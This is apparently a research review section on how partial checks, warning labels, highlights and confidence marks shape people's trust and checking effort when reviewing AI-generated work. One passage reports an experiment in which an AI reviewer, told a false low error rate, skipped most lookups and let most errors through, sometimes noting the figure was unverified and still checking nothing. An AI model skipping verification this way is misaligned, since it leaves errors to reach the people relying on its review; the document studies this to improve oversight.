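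In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true, on a scale from 0 to 1. One group saw warnings on 6 of the 12 false headlines, and a control group saw no warnings. False headlines had an average rating of 0.220 in the control group. In the warning group, they averaged 0.187 with a warning and 0.229 without one. True headlines averaged 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the warning group. The increases for headlines without warnings were statistically significant but tiny, perhaps because many participants overlooked the warnings or didn't understand them.

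The second study used a warning that was hard to miss, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, learned at the start that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines and read instructions explaining that a headline without a label was either unchecked or true. Another group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, so a missing label could only mean that the headline was unchecked. The table shows how often participants said they would consider sharing each kind of headline.

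| | No labels (control) | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline with a label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline with a label | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" labels were in use, people became more willing to share all unlabeled headlines. The average increase was about as large as the increase an explicit "TRUE" label produced for true headlines. When both labels were in use, people shared unlabeled headlines slightly less than the control group did.

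By these figures, warnings would increase the sharing of false headlines overall if fact-checkers caught fewer than about a third of them. A false headline without a warning gains less sharing than one with a warning loses, but the gain applies to every false headline the fact-checkers miss. This calculation assumes that the gain stays the same size when coverage is low, though Pennycook and colleagues note that it may shrink if people believe most headlines are unchecked.

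### What a missing mark is worth

People who trust unmarked headlines more are not necessarily making a mistake. Pennycook and colleagues show that the effect also follows from Bayesian reasoning. Suppose fact-checkers examine a headline with probability c, and reach the wrong verdict on those they examine with probability e. A true headline then escapes a warning with probability 1 − ce, and a false one with probability 1 − c(1 − e). If the fact-checkers are right more often than wrong, a true headline is more likely to escape, so a missing warning is evidence of truth. It multiplies the odds that the headline is true by

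(1 − ce) / (1 − c(1 − e))

If the fact-checkers make no mistakes, this is 1/(1 − c). It has the same form as the 1/q rule for a pass, because 1 − c is the probability that a false headline goes unnoticed.

In the second study, c was 0.75, so a missing warning should have multiplied the odds that a headline was true by 4. Someone who first assumed that half the headlines were true should have become 80% confident in each unlabeled one, which matches the 16 of 20 unlabeled headlines that were true. In the first study, 12 of 18 were true, which would justify a rise from 50% to 67%, but the average accuracy rating rose by about 0.01. An accuracy rating isn't a probability, and participants in the first study did not know how many headlines the fact-checkers had examined. Still, neither study shows that people gave missing warnings too much weight on average.

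Readers may trust unmarked headlines too much if they overestimate how many have been checked. If fact-checkers have examined only 5% of headlines, the absence of a warning should raise a reader's confidence that a headline is true from 50% to just 51%. A reader who thinks fact-checkers have examined 75% will be 80% confident, which is about 29 percentage points too high. In the "FALSE"-only group, 38% made this kind of error, saying afterwards that the unlabeled headlines had passed a check, although the instructions had explained that some were unchecked. Adding "TRUE" labels reduced this to 16%.

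The same reasoning applies to marks on the market report. Suppose each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, and a reviewer checks a random half of them without making mistakes. The error rate among the unmarked claims depends on whether she marks the claims she finds true, the ones she finds false, or both.

| Claims the reviewer marks | What an unmarked claim may be | Chance that it is false |
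|---|---|---|
| Only those she found false | Unchecked, or checked and true | 5.3% |
| Only those she found true | Unchecked, or checked and false | 18.2% |
| All those she checked | Unchecked | 10% |

The report and the check are the same in every row, but an unmarked claim is more than three times as likely to be false in the second row as in the first. A colleague who receives the report with a few ticks in the margin can't tell whether the second or the third row applies unless the reviewer explains what she did with the claims that failed. If all 5 claims she checked were correct, as in the original example, the unmarked claims are all unchecked, and her colleague learns no more from the ticks than from being told that all 5 passed.

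### Labels that are not about truth

A mark can also change how people read unmarked material even when the mark is unrelated to accuracy. Several governments now require labels on AI-generated images, which indicate how an image was made but not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether news posts with images were true. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or wrong.

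The labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but also made them less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a standard measure where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels.

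The comparison behind the second side effect combines the two groups that saw labels, so some of its human-made images were wrongly labeled "AI-Generated". A wrong label should make people more suspicious of the claim, so the comparison probably underestimates the effect.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the platform to label everything false, or that the labels drew their attention away from older tricks, such as using real photographs out of context. Either way, this survey is better evidence that readers made a mistake than the headline studies are, because its claims were true equally often with AI images and with photographs, so a missing label was no evidence that a claim was true. But the participants couldn't have known this, and on real platforms AI images may accompany more false claims than photographs do.

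People also relied on the labels despite doubting them. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67% believed they had noticed AI images that had no label. People who saw unreliable labels were worse at rejecting false claims that came with AI images than people who saw correct labels.

Platforms leave much AI-generated content unlabeled. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard signals of AI origin were labeled. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in high-risk contexts had a label. If half of all images were AI-generated and platforms labeled 61% of those, 28% of the unlabeled images would still be AI-generated. If platforms labeled 33%, the share would be 40%.

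The effect may not extend to every kind of content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover to unlabeled headlines in an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines. Images may affect people differently from text, so the same result may not hold for a written report.

### Mammograms without a prompt

Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that analyzes a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and places prompts only on areas that may show cancer. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Because the software analyzes the whole image, an area without a prompt has always been checked in some way, unlike an unmarked headline, but the software misses some cancers.

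In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 film readers judge 60 sets of mammograms with the CAD software's output and 19 others judge the same sets without it. Half the sets showed cancer. Readers with the software detected fewer of the cancers on average, and the difference was largest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly.

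The researchers chose cases so that the software's output was wrong for half of the cancers, which made the test harder for the software than clinical use would be. A radiologist who had learned from ordinary cases that a missing prompt is reassuring would do badly on this set, even if that habit worked well in the clinic. The two groups were also in separate studies, so some of the difference could come from the readers.

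The absence of a flag can justify more trust in a claim and still lead a reader to miss errors. Suppose software checks all 40 claims in the market report and flags 80% of the false ones and none of the true ones. If 10% of the claims are false, the chance that an unflagged claim is false drops to 2.2%, so the reviewer is right to trust it more. But the report still contains an average of 0.8 unflagged errors, which only the reviewer can catch. If reading as carefully as before would have caught half of them, skipping the unflagged claims doubles the average number missed, from 0.4 to 0.8.

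### Partial highlighting and accuracy

Highlights in AI answers can make people worse at spotting errors. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the model first restates the question with its key facts tagged, then tags the places in its answer that use those facts. The interface displays the tags as colored highlights. A highlight shows that the model took something from the question, not that anyone has checked it.

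To test the effect on people, Nguyen and colleagues had 63 students judge whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct. Each student judged 10 answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
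| Correct answers that students recognized as correct | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers that students recognized as wrong | 55% | 72% |

Students with highlights accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without them. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence that highlights helped with correct answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, and the reported standard deviations describe differences between students, the increase in wrong answers accepted is about 2.6 times its standard error. The gain for correct answers is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

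Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. According to the figures in the table, this holds if more than about 75% of answers are correct. But overall accuracy treats rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. If a model is right 90% of the time, students with highlights would accept about 76 correct and 4.5 wrong answers out of every 100, while students without them would accept 71 correct and 2.8 wrong. In safety work, where accepting one error may be much worse than taking an unnecessary second look, the highlights could do more harm than good.

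The experiment can't show exactly how the highlights misled students. An answer can copy every number correctly from the question and then multiply where it should divide. The highlights on the numbers may have made the unhighlighted step look sound, or students may have judged the answer by how well organized it looked. Asking students to find the faulty step would help separate these explanations. Readers may respond to citations similarly, since a citation also shows where a claim supposedly comes from without showing that the source supports it.

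### Hiding the doubtful parts

Instead of marking doubtful text, a system can remove it. The reader then sees a shorter answer in which everything appears to have passed. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared this approach with highlighting in an experiment with 148 employees of one company. Participants read four biographies of little-known people, written by ChatGPT. On average, a biography contained 34 separate facts, of which 43% were wrong according to human annotators. One group saw the original text and the others saw one of four versions:

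- false content highlighted in orange;
- true content highlighted in blue;
- false content removed, with a mark to show the gap;
- false content replaced by something vaguer, such as "another country" instead of "Paris".

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the Wikipedia article to check. At the end, they rated the system's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

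| Version | Average trust rating | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| False content highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| True content highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| False content removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| False content made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Both hiding methods raised trust significantly above the other three versions. The increase was at least partly justified, because the researchers had made the text more accurate. Participants rated the correctness of these biographies at about 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for the originals. They also judged more statements correctly than participants who saw the false content highlighted, though not significantly more than those who saw the original text.

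The version with true content highlighted most resembles a report with ticks beside the verified claims. Every true fact was highlighted, so a reader who understood the system could have concluded that anything unhighlighted was false. Yet participants did no better than with the original text. The orange highlights contained the same information, and participants who saw them got the fewest statements right, although the difference from the original text wasn't significant. The experiment had about 30 people per group and could have missed moderate effects, but it gives no sign that people use a missing mark efficiently, even when the marks are perfect.

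Real detectors make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when the doubtful parts disappear. If a detector had removed only 80% of the false facts from these biographies, about 13% of the remaining facts would still have been false, compared with 43% originally, and the reader would have had no mark to help her find them. The vague version is riskier in this respect because it doesn't show where the system intervened. Do and Geyer acknowledge that their results depend on accurate detection, and say the results do not apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that require human checking.

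### Marking every part

If the problem is that readers don't know what a missing mark means, one remedy is to mark every claim, and software can already score claims automatically. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on that reads a language model's internal activity, divides its answer into short factual pieces and estimates how uncertain each piece is. This adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to process the text. But the add-on was trained on data that counts a claim as uncertain when the model's other answers to the same prompt fail to support it, so a mistake the model makes every time could get a low uncertainty score. These scores should therefore look different from marks that show a person has checked the source.

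Readers may mistake a confidence rating for verification. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Others read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, or as the share of it that was right. If every claim in a report has a score, readers who share the first interpretation would conclude that the whole report has been checked.

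*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared complete and partial marking. In two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees, participants read an AI answer with deliberate errors next to a reliable source. They saw the answer first without marks, then with every phrase colored from red to green by its factual accuracy, with color only on phrases that scored below a threshold, and with numerical scores. They also saw versions that marked single terms instead of phrases. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7 for the versions that colored phrases.

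| | No marks | Only low-scoring phrases colored | Every phrase colored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.22 | 3.31 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.38 | 3.67 |
| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.53 | 4.74 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 4.58 | 5.03 |

Participants preferred the version with every phrase colored, but the two kinds of marking did not differ significantly in trust or ease of checking. Trust rose with both. Every participant saw the unmarked answer first and heard about the scores afterward, so some of the increase could come from the order or the explanation.

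It is unclear whether the increase in trust is good. In Do and Geyer's experiment, trust rose because the text had improved, but here the text stayed the same, and about half of it was wrong in the first experiment. The participants may have reasonably put more trust in a system that flags its own errors. Do and colleagues found a pattern that fits this: people who had first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust when they saw the marks, while the others raised theirs. But the first group had only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other, and people who start with unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time anyway. Participants also rated how easy the answer was to check, but the experiments did not measure how many errors they found. The ratings can't replace that measurement, because highlights made the students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment faster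 but worse at catching wrong answers.

Complete marking can also overwhelm readers. In their second experiment, when Do and colleagues put a numerical score on every term, the average rating for ease of checking fell from 4.81 to 3.57. One answer had 39 marked terms, about as many as the market report has claims.

Some readers prefer partial marking. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people about long AI answers, and some wanted to see only the most doubtful parts. The researchers built a tool that ranks the uncertain passages, explains what is doubtful about each and suggests how to check it. They then compared it with a display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both to verify AI answers before passing them to a teammate, with a limited number of checks. They used their checks more efficiently with the ranked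 list and found the work less demanding. The tool also offered explanations that the other display lacked, so the result doesn't show that partial marking is better in itself. A ranked list helps a reviewer decide what to check next, but a teammate who receives the finished document may assume that an unlisted passage passed a check.

The largest of the recent studies, an experiment with 5,151 people, suggests that marks have a limited effect on trust. Warren and colleagues attached confidence ratings or sources to chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The marks slightly changed how people rated the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. However, each mark applied to a whole answer, and readers of a partly checked report seldom learn whether the unchecked claims were correct.

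None of these experiments tested an explicit "not checked" label. The best evidence for one is the second headline study, in which a missing label came to mean "unchecked" once true headlines had labels too. That removed the implied truth effect, but people also became less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked. If the same happened with the market report, readers would lose some justified trust in the 35 unchecked claims, most of which are true.

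A reviewer could state in one line at the top of the report that they checked 5 of the 40 claims at random and found them all correct. This would take less work than adding 35 more labels, and it would tell readers how many claims were checked, which they need to know to interpret a missing mark. The line may not be enough, though, since more than a third of the "FALSE"-only group in the headline study misunderstood the missing labels despite similar instructions. Researchers could test this by giving people the same report with ticks alone, with ticks and the line at the top, or with a label on every claim. They would need to measure both how much readers trust the unchecked claims and how many planted errors they find there.

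## Do reviewers look less carefully once part of a work has checked out?

After one part of a work checks out, a reviewer can read the rest too carelessly even if she trusts it exactly as much as she should. But reading less carefully isn't necessarily a mistake. If errors have become less likely, she may have better uses for her time. To show that reviewers relax too much, a researcher needs a benchmark for how carefully they should read, as well as one for how much they should trust the unchecked claims.

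### How much checking is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives such a benchmark by treating checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the probability that the reviewer finds it within V minutes is

s = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. This probability is the *checker sensitivity*, the chance that someone who examines faulty work notices the fault. If κ is 5 minutes, then 5 minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, 10 minutes finds 86% and 15 minutes finds 95%, so each extra minute is worth less than the one before.

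When to stop depends on how common and how costly errors are. Write q for the probability that the draft contains an error, R for the minutes it takes to repair one, and c for the minutes it costs later if nobody catches it. After V minutes, one more minute of checking saves about q(c − R)exp(−V/κ)/κ minutes on average. The reviewer should stop when that saving falls to one minute, which happens at

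V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend 12.3 minutes on each draft. After the best amount of checking, the share of drafts that still contain an error is q†, for any starting q above q†. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the result more accurate, until the AI is so good that she should stop checking.

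Now suppose she thinks errors are m times rarer than they are. She spends κ ln(m) fewer minutes checking and lets through m times as many errors. Once the cost of those errors is included, she loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft. With κ at 5 and m at 10, she saves about 12 minutes on the clock, but the extra errors cost about 46 minutes later, for an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. (This assumes that more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error. If fewer do, she skips the check altogether and loses less.) The opposite mistake is much cheaper. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are costs her only 7 minutes.

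Lijo's model covers beliefs about a whole draft before any checking, so applying it after one part has passed is an inference. The simplest way is to treat each unchecked claim in the market report as a small draft of its own and leave the model's other parameters unchanged. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, finding 5 claims correct lowers the expected error rate for each of the others from 10% to 6.7%. The best checking time per claim then falls by about a sixth, from 12.3 to 10.3 minutes. The overconfident reader from the earlier example, who was 98% sure of each claim when 93.3% was justified, would spend only 4.3 minutes. She would leave errors in 2.8% of the claims instead of 0.85%, for a net loss of 5.6 minutes per claim.

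At this rate, checking all 35 remaining claims properly would take six hours. A reviewer with one hour is therefore checking too little even before part of the work has checked out, unless a missed error would waste much less than ten hours.

The exact formulas depend on the shape of the detection curve and assume that a draft has at most one important error. Lijo also proves a weaker result for any detection curve, that believing errors are less likely never makes more checking worthwhile. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theory of how people behave, similarly assumes that when checking is optional, people check less if the assistant seems reliable or the check takes effort, and more if they are confident in their ability to evaluate evidence.

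### AI reviewers with a false record

Lijo tested the over-trust effect on an AI reviewer because he could set the true error rate and count every check. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received one-page briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' quarterly financial filings. It could look up any line of a company's statement, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours.

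The main comparison used the same 40 drafts in each condition, and 30% of them contained one wrong figure. Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate in one condition and said it was 3% in another. In a third, he said 3% but added a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified.

| What the reviewer read about the error rate | Average lookups | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
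|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | about 9 | 0% |
| 3% (false) | 1.9 | 22.5% |
| 3% (false), with the warning | 2.1 | 17.5% |

The false record made the AI reviewer check about 7 fewer figures and miss 9 of the 12 errors. By the times given in its instructions, skipping those checks saved 21 minutes per draft, but missing the errors lost 135 minutes. The warning made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

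The false record led the reviewer to check less but didn't make it more lenient. The reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, and all 16 errors it missed under the false record came from reviews in which it never looked up such a line. Skipping the check was also a sensible way to follow its instructions if the record was true, because at an error rate of 3%, a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an average of 18.

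The model predicts that a reviewer will adjust its effort gradually, but this reviewer usually checked everything or nothing. When it knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught 32% of the errors in a separate test. If other reviewers switch in the same way, seeing one part pass a check could lead them to stop checking altogether, because even a slight change in their beliefs can push the believed error rate below the level where a full check is worthwhile.

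This result comes from one model with explicit costs, and the model's beliefs came from a number in its instructions instead of its own checks. It is good evidence that a false belief about reliability can do harm entirely by changing how much effort goes into checking. It doesn't show that finding 5 figures correct would produce such a belief.

The closest human parallel that Lijo discusses is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants working without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took an average of 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Either over-trust or low stakes would explain this, since consultants may reasonably decide that a wrong answer in an experiment doesn't matter much.

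### People after a run of good work

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used software projects' review records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 code changes by AI agents during seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews, and reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone.

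Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than a justified rise in trust. They argue that reviewers who were only updating their beliefs would approve more changes but still inspect each one as closely as before. But in Lijo's model, a reviewer who correctly learns that errors are rarer should also spend less time looking for them. Comments are also an ambiguous measure of effort, because a careful reader has less to write about a good change than about a bad one. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. The data therefore show that people approved more and wrote less, but not that they checked too little. The study also compares separate pieces of work, not the checked and unchecked parts of a single piece.

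*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes similar evidence from hiring. In one study, experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. The researchers interpreted this as "falling asleep at the wheel", meaning that good AI led people to put in less effort.

People also find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% lowered the detection rate from about 93% to 70%. This resembles a long series of passed checks, since the searcher finds nothing in image after image. Because there were fewer targets, total misses still fell, from 3.5 per 100 images to 0.3. The lower detection rate may be acceptable when errors are minor, but it means that someone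 looking for one rare and dangerous fault in an AI's code is about a quarter less likely to catch it if it is there.

The effect may take time to develop, and five correct claims are a much shorter run than hundreds of empty images. Ding and colleagues expected participants to check citations less often over ten chatbot answers, either from tiredness or from growing trust, but found no significant trend. Trust ratings also did not change significantly on the questions after a check, even when the citation was a random one.

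That experiment counted even moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address as a check, yet participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and most never checked any. More citations led to more checking. Of the people who saw five per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. The number of citations was random, so this comparison is stronger evidence than the link between checking and lower trust, which is only a correlation. With so few checks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in trust or effort after a check.

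### Later parts get less attention anyway

A reviewer may read page 30 less carefully than page 3 even if nothing on page 3 reassured her. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a code change of five files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half of the participants. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. One bug was a condition that left out a borderline case, and 61% of participants found it when its file came first, compared with 36% when its file came last. The difference for the other bug was in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance.

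These participants also allow a rough comparison between people who found a problem early and people who missed it. Of the 60 who found the bug in the first file, 43% also found the one in the last file. Of the 46 who missed the first bug, and so may have thought that file was sound, 35% found the last one. A false sense of security could explain this difference, but so could skill, since better reviewers would be more likely to find both bugs. Fregnan and colleagues found no significant association between finding one bug and finding the other.

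The effect of position seems small in ordinary projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 code changes from 182 projects. The share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. Only large changes have a thirtieth file, so part of that difference may come from the kind of change. Attention declined more clearly as changes grew. Each extra file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, and by that estimate, going from one file to ten more than halves the odds. Yet files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, which is another reason not to treat comments as a measure of careful checking.

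This is another reason to randomize which claims participants verify in an experiment on partial checks. If everyone verified the first five claims and then read on, their attention would probably drop regardless of what they found.

### Auditors with a favorable first impression

Many auditors assess a client's business strategy and the risks it faces before they check its individual accounts. O'Donnell and Schultz (2005), in *The halo effect in business risk audits*, suspected that this first step could create a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences judgments about details. They gave experienced auditors accounts whose changes didn't fit what the auditors knew about the client's operations. Such a mismatch can be a sign of error or fraud, so it should normally make an auditor rate the account as riskier.

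In two laboratory experiments, auditors who had assessed a company's business strategy were less likely than those who had not to raise their risk ratings for accounts with inconsistent changes. Auditors who had reached a favorable view were also less likely to raise them than those who had reached an unfavorable one. O'Donnell and Schultz concluded that the overall assessment made auditors more tolerant of the inconsistencies. Auditors use risk ratings to decide how much to test, so a rating that stays too low can lead to too little checking.

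A favorable assessment of a whole work influences how a reviewer judges its details. This differs from a pass on one part, but a spot check can produce a favorable view of the whole. A reviewer who has found 5 figures correct may decide that the market report is careful work, and then see an implausible growth rate on page 9 as a surprising fact about the market instead of a possible mistake. She would have noticed the warning sign and explained it away, so asking her to spend more time reading might not prevent the harm.

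Later tests have given weaker support. In *Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (2010), 90 audit partners judged a control that a client had put in place to make up for a weakness elsewhere in its procedures. Information about the overall level of risk did not affect their judgments, but a serious weakness in an unrelated area led them to demand a more precise control and more testing. As in the gauge experiments, a problem in one part affected how people judged a sound part, and it increased their effort instead of reducing it.

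Another experiment repeated the 2005 design on a different audit case, with 40 experienced auditors from two of the Big Four accounting firms. It found no strong evidence that assessing the client's strategy produced a halo effect. Each of the four groups had only about 10 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The audit halo effect is therefore plausible but not well established, and it may depend on the case and the kind of judgment auditors make.

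### Finding one fault and missing the next

People may also relax after a check that fails. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss others in it, an effect called *satisfaction of search*. It can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021). The original explanation was that radiologists stopped looking once they had found something because they felt they had done their job. The reviewer of the market report might do the same after catching a false sales figure, although a report with one error is usually more likely to contain others.

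In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation with faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Some photographs contained a face that was easy to see, some a face that was hard to see, and some both. Participants marked every face they found and decided when to stop searching, but had to average 30 seconds per image. The hard face was identical whether or not the easy one was present.

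| | 60 people with no radiology training | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hard face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the hard face when an easy one was also present | 48.1% | 50.0% |

The untrained participants also stopped sooner after finding something. When they found the easy face but missed the hard one, they searched for 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a hard face shown alone. Those who usually kept searching longer after their first find showed a smaller effect. This supports the idea that reduced effort causes some of the misses, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). The radiologists also ended such trials sooner, after an average of 21 seconds instead of 32.

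People can also miss a second problem without stopping early. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment with chest X-rays in which radiologists missed more abnormalities when a second one was present but spent just as long on the image. Eye-tracking research also shows that radiologists usually look at the abnormality they miss but fail to recognize it. Two other explanations have some support. Searchers may start looking for things like the one they just found, or the first find may occupy attention and memory they need to find the next. If the same happens with documents, a reviewer who has caught a wrong sales figure may look for more wrong figures and overlook a citation that doesn't support its claim.

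Satisfaction of search occurs after someone finds a problem, so it is not direct evidence about what happens when a part checks out. It does show that people can put too little effort into checking the rest of a work for reasons other than trusting it too much. However, the code reviewers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment showed no sign of this effect, so it may be weaker when the material is split into separate files.

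### Work that looks finished

Some outputs may discourage checking even before anyone has verified any part of them. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. About 12% of them produced an *artifact*, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

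Anthropic offers three explanations. People may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. Artifacts may also involve tasks where factual accuracy matters less, such as designing a screen layout. Or users may evaluate artifacts elsewhere, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, which would not appear in the data. The third explanation is especially relevant here, because a user who runs a program and sees it work has checked only part of it, and may then accept its design and documentation unread. In the data, that user looks the same as one who never checked anything.

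In the same data, people were 5.6 times more likely to question the model's reasoning in conversations where they built on earlier answers to refine the work than in other conversations. This correlation may only mean that people have more opportunities to ask in long conversations, or that careful people have longer ones. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that people generally become less critical the more they work on an output.

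### What might keep people checking

One possible remedy is accountability, meaning that people expect to have to justify their judgments to someone. In the experiment with 40 auditors, accountability did not make them respond significantly more to accounts that didn't fit the client's business. It may have made them somewhat more cautious about the client's internal controls, but not about its strategic risk. This is a poor test of the remedy, because the auditors had shown no clear halo effect for accountability to correct. Accountability might also produce more paperwork instead of more checking, since a reviewer required to document five checks can do so without reading the other 35 claims any more carefully.

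Another approach is to make people form their own judgment before they accept the AI's. This is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a design that interrupts quick acceptance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a study that paired cognitive forcing functions with wrong AI suggestions about nutrition, and measured how often people disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were. In the market report, the reviewer could write down her own conclusions from the figures before reading the AI's, so that she could compare the two even if the 5 correct figures had reassured her. But this takes extra time and works only for conclusions she can reach herself, so it is least useful for AI work beyond her expertise.

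Better information about where errors are likely can also help reviewers direct their checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw an uncertainty rating for an AI's whole answer reported searching the internet on 51% of trials with wrong answers and 40% of trials with right ones. People who saw no rating, or saw uncertainty marked token by token (roughly word by word), did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Checking that doesn't depend on where the errors are is largely wasted effort, so directing it better can help more than a general increase in checking.

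Research on satisfaction of search suggests a different remedy. Laboratory searchers missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared after they found it, or when they saw the same display again later without it. For a report, the equivalent would be to correct the first error and reread a clean copy later. Technical aids have worked less well. Adamo and colleagues report that contrast-enhanced images made the problem worse and that computer prompts usually made no difference.

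The clearest results come from stating the true error rate, though only with AI reviewers. When Lijo's reviewer was told that 30% of drafts contained an error, it caught all 12 errors. Correcting the number worked far better than warning the reviewer not to rely on it. Lijo also cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which language models reviewing code recovered their ability to detect faults when misleading background information was removed, but not when they were only warned about it. If people respond similarly, hiding an AI's unverified record from reviewers would protect them better than putting a disclaimer next to it.

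Someone has to measure the true error rate first, and a short spot check can't do that. After k checks with no errors, the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). After 5 clean checks, that is 45%. In Lijo's example, where checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to 0.85%, it would take 352 clean checks in a row to justify stopping. That is about nine reports of 40 claims each, and the reviewer would need more because errors tend to cluster within a report. An organization could also plant known errors in the work to keep the apparent error rate from falling too low.

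Telling reviewers the true error rate doesn't always make them check more. When Lijo truthfully told the reviewer that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, which was close to the best policy given the costs in its instructions. An organization that wants reviewers to keep looking for rare but very harmful faults also has to tell them how much harm a missed one would do.

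## How should the parts to be checked be chosen?

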